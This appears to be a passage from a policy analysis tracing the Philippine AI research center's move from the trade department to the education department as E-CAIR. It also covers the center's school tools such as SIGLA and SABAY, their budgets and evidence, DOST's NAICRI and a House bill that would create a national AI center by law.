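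Chi reported in *'This is the future'* that the team was already designing tools for student well-being before the transfer. DepEd celebrated E-CAIR's "second anniversary" on 19 November 2026, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd to expand AI tools for early screening, dropout prevention in 2027* (2026). That would put its start in November 2024, three months before the launch, so the scientists may have begun working for DepEd around then.

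### Two explanations for the move

Angara told reporters at the launch that the center had been under DTI but "it seems like it's no longer a priority under the current administration". He had therefore proposed using it for education. He presumably meant the new leadership at DTI, since Marcos was president throughout. Legara thanked Angara for "adopting" the center.

Cristina Roque, Pascual's successor, gave a different reason two months later. She said that "research does not belong to the DTI" and that DepEd had the expertise in the field, according to Malaya's *DepEd to host PH Center for AI Research* (2025).

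Roque's view was a reversal for her department, which had asked for money for an AI research center in two budget cycles. Her position was defensible, but it supported moving the center to DOST, not to DepEd. Angara's account better explains where the center went, since he said he wanted it. The two explanations are compatible. The center lost its backing at DTI because Roque did not think the department should do research, and Angara offered to take it.

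Chi wrote that a partnership with the Southeast Asian Ministers of Education Organization (SEAMEO), a regional intergovernmental body, "secured" the center's place in DepEd. DepEd described the partnership only as a way to make the Philippines a regional hub for AI in education. It is unclear whether SEAMEO supplied money, employed staff or only lent its name.

### What moved and what did not

Most of the known staff moved to E-CAIR. Legara became its managing director, and Ibañez remained her deputy. Two of the four data scientists from the 2024 launch, Minoza and Bundoc, presented E-CAIR's work at a forum in June 2025, according to the government's economic think tank, PIDS (2025). Aldaba, the former DTI undersecretary, became E-CAIR's strategic adviser, according to her profile on Development Asia.

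Roque handed over ten high-powered computers to the education department on 15 April 2025. DTI had bought them through Tatak Pinoy, its program for Philippine industry, and they were meant to help complete the transfer by June, according to the Daily Guardian's *DTI, DepEd Launch AI Program to Modernize Education*.

The service to companies did not move to the education department. DepEd's launch statement still mentioned "industry partners" and the private sector, but the partners listed on ECAIR's website, *AI Research for Philippine Education*, are all public bodies. They include SEAMEO's innovation center, the agencies for higher education and skills training, and a DOST institute for industrial technology, but not DTI.

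The center's official mission changed more slowly than its work. *Transforming the Philippine Education Landscape through AI and Data Science* (Ibañez, 2025), a slide presentation for the June forum, gave a mission to "enhance industry competitiveness" and a vision of a country that "attracts top-tier multinational companies". The vision also called the Philippines a "premier destination for AI-driven innovation", almost word for word what DTI had said in 2024. A few slides later, the presentation listed the center's seven projects, all for schools. The newer mission on the website puts education first but still includes "industry development".

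The move had an advantage for the scientists. At DTI they were supposed to serve small firms, multinationals and government agencies, and to find paying clients among them. At DepEd they had one client, which already had problems to solve, data to work with and schools where they could test the results.

### The seven tools

DTI and DepEd promised in April 2025 that seven tools would be ready in June, but most were not finished by then. The tools' names are also Filipino words.

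| Tool | Purpose | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| DUNONG | Process the qualifying exam for school heads and show where candidates lack skills | In use for the 2025 exam |
| TALINO | Map schools' needs so that private donors can find schools to help | First phase handed to DepEd's donor program |
| SALIKSEEK | Answer staff questions about education data, using generative AI | Handed to DepEd's planning and technology offices |
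| LIGTAS | Map the risk of floods, landslides and extreme heat at schools | Prototype due by the end of 2025 |
| PAARAL | Study where subsidies for private schooling fall short | First findings in June 2025 |
| SABAY | Screen young pupils for learning and speech difficulties | Nationwide use planned for 2027 |
| SIGLA | Screen pupils for malnutrition from photographs | Ten-school pilot finished, 100 schools planned |

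PAARAL is the closest of these to ordinary policy research. It used open data on roads and school locations to build a network showing how far apart schools were and which areas had few options. It found that students who used a government voucher to attend a private senior high school still paid an average of about 20,000 pesos themselves, on top of a 9,000-peso subsidy. This finding would be useful whatever method produced it. However, PAARAL was missing from DepEd's progress report that September, as described in Manila Bulletin's *AI in Philippine education* (2025).

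DepEd's results for the other tools are mostly its own estimates of time and money saved. It said SALIKSEEK had cut the time needed to get data from weeks to seconds. It also said DUNONG had saved 5 million pesos in 2025, partly by reducing how much of the exam DepEd outsourced, and was helping to fill more than 24,000 vacancies for school leaders. That year 4,410 candidates passed the exam, according to the Daily Tribune (2025), enough to fill less than a fifth of those vacancies. Processing the exam faster is useful, but it does not show that DepEd is choosing better principals.

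At the center's year-end gathering in December 2025, Angara said there was "marked improvement" in the quality of DepEd's data but "still a long way to go", according to Manila Bulletin's *Inside DepEd's AI initiative* (2025).

### SIGLA: measuring children from a photograph

Philippine schools check every pupil for malnutrition at the start of the year. Teachers measure the children by hand and type in the results. SIGLA (System for Intelligent Growth and Learner Anthropometry) would replace much of this with a phone. A teacher photographs a kindergarten pupil, and software estimates the child's height and weight from that single picture, according to *Meet Karl Satinitigan*, an interview published by EdTech Hub, a research group with British government support.

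The software then classifies the child by World Health Organization standards, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd pilots AI tool to cut teacher workload in nutrition screening* (2026). Under those standards, children are stunted if their height is more than two standard deviations below the median for their age and sex. For a five-year-old, one standard deviation is a little under five centimeters, so an error of two or three centimeters can lead to a child being misclassified. Legara said people would review the results and that the tool was meant to flag children who might need a closer look.

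E-CAIR got approval for a pilot in ten Metro Manila schools in the third quarter of 2025. By about November it had completed the pilot in only one. Satinitigan, whom EdTech Hub had assigned to help the team, attributed the delay to the center's position in DepEd. The center had supporters at cabinet level, but many lower-level staff did not know whether its scientists were colleagues or outsiders. The scientists, who came from companies and universities, did not understand the department's approval procedures. These problems were a direct result of moving the center. EdTech Hub organized workshops, looked for allies inside the department and paid for some of the data collection while the approvals went through. The team finished the pilot in all ten schools by March 2026.

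By then the danger was that DepEd would roll out SIGLA too quickly. E-CAIR presented it to Marcos in January, and Satinitigan said he was "excited". Senior officials wanted it in every public school straight away. Satinitigan said the government was looking for a success story at a time of corruption scandals. E-CAIR argued for starting with 100 schools, and the trouble it had had with ten schools strengthened its argument. A larger trial would add costs such as storing children's pictures securely, briefing parents and traveling to remote schools. The team hoped to start collecting data by about August 2026 in 100 widely spread schools in areas with severe malnutrition.

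DepEd has published two figures for the time SIGLA saves. In December 2025 it said the time teachers spent entering health data had fallen from 3.75 hours a year to 1.87. In February, DepEd (2026) estimated a saving of 60,000 hours a year for about 34,000 teachers, or a little under two hours each. The two figures probably describe the same saving. The Daily Tribune attributed the first to a cleanup of inconsistent health records. That saving can't have come from the photographs, because the pilot had not yet covered ten schools in December.

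At the same event in February, an E-CAIR manager said AI was saving teachers "millions of hours". SIGLA's 60,000 hours are a small fraction of that.

Accuracy matters more than either figure, and none of these accounts includes an error rate. In April 2026, DepEd was still checking SIGLA against manual measurements and said wider use would depend on the results, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). Until DepEd publishes the results, it is unclear how many malnourished children the software would miss.

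### The 2026 budget and the plans for 2027

In January 2026, DepEd announced 100 million pesos for an AI center. Most or all of it was probably for E-CAIR, though the reports leave some doubt. GMA News' *DepEd allocates P100M for AI center* did not name E-CAIR and described a new center that would train students, with a curriculum that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing for free. But Angara said "we put up an AI center", which suggests one that already existed, and the ABS-CBN headline (Domingo, *DepEd allocates P100M to operate MIT-reviewed AI center*) used "operate" where GMA News used "establish". DepEd had also said in December that it expected more money for E-CAIR in the 2026 budget.

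If so, the move greatly improved the center's finances. The amount is almost three times the 35 million pesos a year that Pascual had announced, and half the yearly sum DTI had originally requested. E-CAIR also no longer had to support itself with income from research contracts.

In late 2026, the center's website listed more than 13 active projects, and DepEd used the November anniversary to announce two expansions for 2027. Talaan, a newer system that flags students at risk of dropping out, would go to 300 schools, and SABAY to Grade 2 classes nationwide.

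SABAY uses a child's speech during short activities to indicate whether the child may need a fuller assessment. It takes about 14.5 minutes per pupil. The tool that teachers use now can take up to two hours, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd expands testing of AI screening tool for Grade 2 pupils* (2026). The comparison somewhat overstates SABAY's advantage, because it sets a typical time against a maximum. DepEd had tested SABAY in ten schools across five regions, so going nationwide in 2027 would be the kind of sudden expansion that E-CAIR had resisted for SIGLA. It would also send more children for assessment, and they would benefit only if DepEd had specialists to see them.

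### Help for companies after CAIR

When DTI handed over the center in April 2025, it had no comparable program for companies and said only that it "plans to explore" AI for small firms.

Its replacement, the DTI AI and Scale-Up Center, opened on 11 August 2026 in a DTI building in Makati. It is a joint project with the internet provider Converge. Companies and startups can watch demonstrations, try out tools, take courses and get technical advice there (Quiambao, 2026, *DTI, Converge open AI center for Filipino businesses*). The announced services do not include research.

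The second center is probably a better fit for most small firms than CAIR was, since demonstrations and advice address the barriers described in DTI's roadmaps more directly than research does. A firm with an unusual problem, such as a crop disease no existing software can recognize, would still need someone to do the research. The two centers opened two years apart, and for most of that time DTI had neither kind of center to offer.

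### NAIS-PH and the division of labor

The government had begun to give DOST the lead on AI three weeks before Roque said research was not DTI's job. NEDA reported that a council approved an AI think tank on 26 March 2025, and the Presidential Communications Office said Marcos put DOST in charge of it. DOST then wrote the National AI Strategy for the Philippines (NAIS-PH). Marcos approved the strategy in May, and it runs until 2028, according to Manila Bulletin's *Bill of rights law needed as Philippines moves deeper into AI sphere* (2026).

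NAIS-PH covers mostly the same topics as DTI's NAISR 2.0, which was less than a year old. The five areas of NAIS-PH are infrastructure, workforce, innovation, data governance and policy, and the deployment of AI. The two strategies differ mainly in who does the work. Ibañez's slides list DTI under five of the seven parts of NAISR 2.0, usually with several other agencies. NAIS-PH gives each job a lead. Newsbytes.PH's *DOST activates NAICRI to anchor PH national AI strategy* (2026) lists DOST for research, the communications technology department (DICT) for infrastructure, DepEd and the Commission on Higher Education for talent, and DTI for commercialization.

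The slides list the two strategies one after the other without explaining how they fit together. In practice, the later one seems to have replaced the earlier one, since the president has approved it and DOST has built a center around it. Under the later strategy's division of labor, CAIR would not have belonged in DTI. E-CAIR also fits poorly, because it builds AI systems in a department assigned to develop talent.

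### NAICRI

DOST opened the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation (NAICRI) at the Manila Hotel on 26 February 2026. DepEd welcomed it the same day, according to Manila Bulletin's *DepEd promotes safe, responsible AI in Philippine schools with NAICRI launch* (2026). The center has three functions, according to DOST-ASTI's *Launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation* (2026), from the DOST institute that works on computing:

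- coordinate research priorities, partnerships and standards across government, universities and industry;
- provide shared computing power, storage and networks;
- run AI platforms and reusable models for agencies and others to adapt, in fields such as health, farming, disasters and traffic.

NAICRI is closer to the N-CAIR of the 2021 roadmap than CAIR ever was. It already has working versions of the shared data and computing facilities planned there. Its computing facility, COARE, has given students and researchers free access since 2014. Another showcase project, a weather forecasting system built with the American company Atmo, cut the time to produce a forecast from three hours to 15 minutes and extended the forecast range from two days to 14. DOST deployed that system in 2024, so it reflects what DOST could already do rather than what NAICRI has added.

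Universities and startups are among the intended users of the shared computers, according to Philstar Tech (2026). The program behind NAICRI is working with a University of the Philippines museum on 3D copies of specimens, and with Metro Manila's traffic authority on a system that recognizes jeepneys and tricycles. The program trained more than 400 researchers, government staff and people from small firms in its first year, according to DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program with R&D Prototypes*. DOST is therefore a second source of help for the companies Pascual had in mind. Science Secretary Renato Solidum said at the launch that only 15 percent of Philippine establishments had adopted advanced AI, mostly larger ones in cities.

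DOST's launch page and progress report do not give a budget for NAICRI. The center belongs to a larger DOST program on computing and AI, which presumably pays for it. *KAIa Natin! DOST unveils local tech to build a future-ready AI ecosystem* (DOST-ASTI, 2025) reports that by May 2025 DOST had put more than 200 million pesos into projects that included robotics, space technology and disaster response. That was nine months before NAICRI opened, and the money covered much more than one center.

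DOST wants NAICRI to provide continuity "beyond political cycles". Franz de Leon, who directs the institute, said the challenge had always been continuity rather than ambition, as earlier AI projects had too often depended on temporary funding or particular teams. CAIR's history supports his view, since the center lost its place in DTI soon after Pascual, who had wanted it, left as secretary.

NAICRI is better protected than CAIR was, mostly because it is under DOST. Research is DOST's job, so a new science secretary is unlikely to say it belongs elsewhere, and COARE has already survived two changes of president. But like CAIR, NAICRI was created by a department rather than by Congress, and its core project runs for only three years. The first real test will come in 2028, when Marcos's term and NAIS-PH both end. For now the center has the department's support. In June 2026 Solidum was still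 describing it as the anchor of the country's AI research, according to Inquirer's *AI, data-driven governance lead discussions at DOST ASTICON 2026* (2026).

### A center created by law?

House Bill 13, which Representative Ferdinand Martin Romualdez and two colleagues introduced in June 2025, is mainly about regulating AI, but it would also create a national AI center that no secretary could move. The center would be called the National Center for AI Research, nearly the same name as in the 2021 roadmap. The bill's text, in Policy Observatory's *HB-00013* (2025), attaches the center to DICT, whose secretary would chair its board. The DOST secretary would be co-chair, and DTI and DepEd would have one representative each.

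The bill would make DICT the fourth department to house a national AI research center, after DTI, DepEd and DOST. It predates NAICRI, so if Congress passed it unchanged, the government would have to decide whether to merge the two centers or run both.

Congress has many proposals to reconcile first. About 40 House bills and seven Senate bills on AI were pending in June 2026, according to Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026). A House working group was still discussing a merged bill on 13 July. One open question was which department should host the proposed AI commission. In a poll at a forum on the bill, 39 percent favored DICT, 35 percent DOST and 17 percent the Office of the President, according to UP-CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* (2026). It is unclear whether the merged bill still includes a research center.
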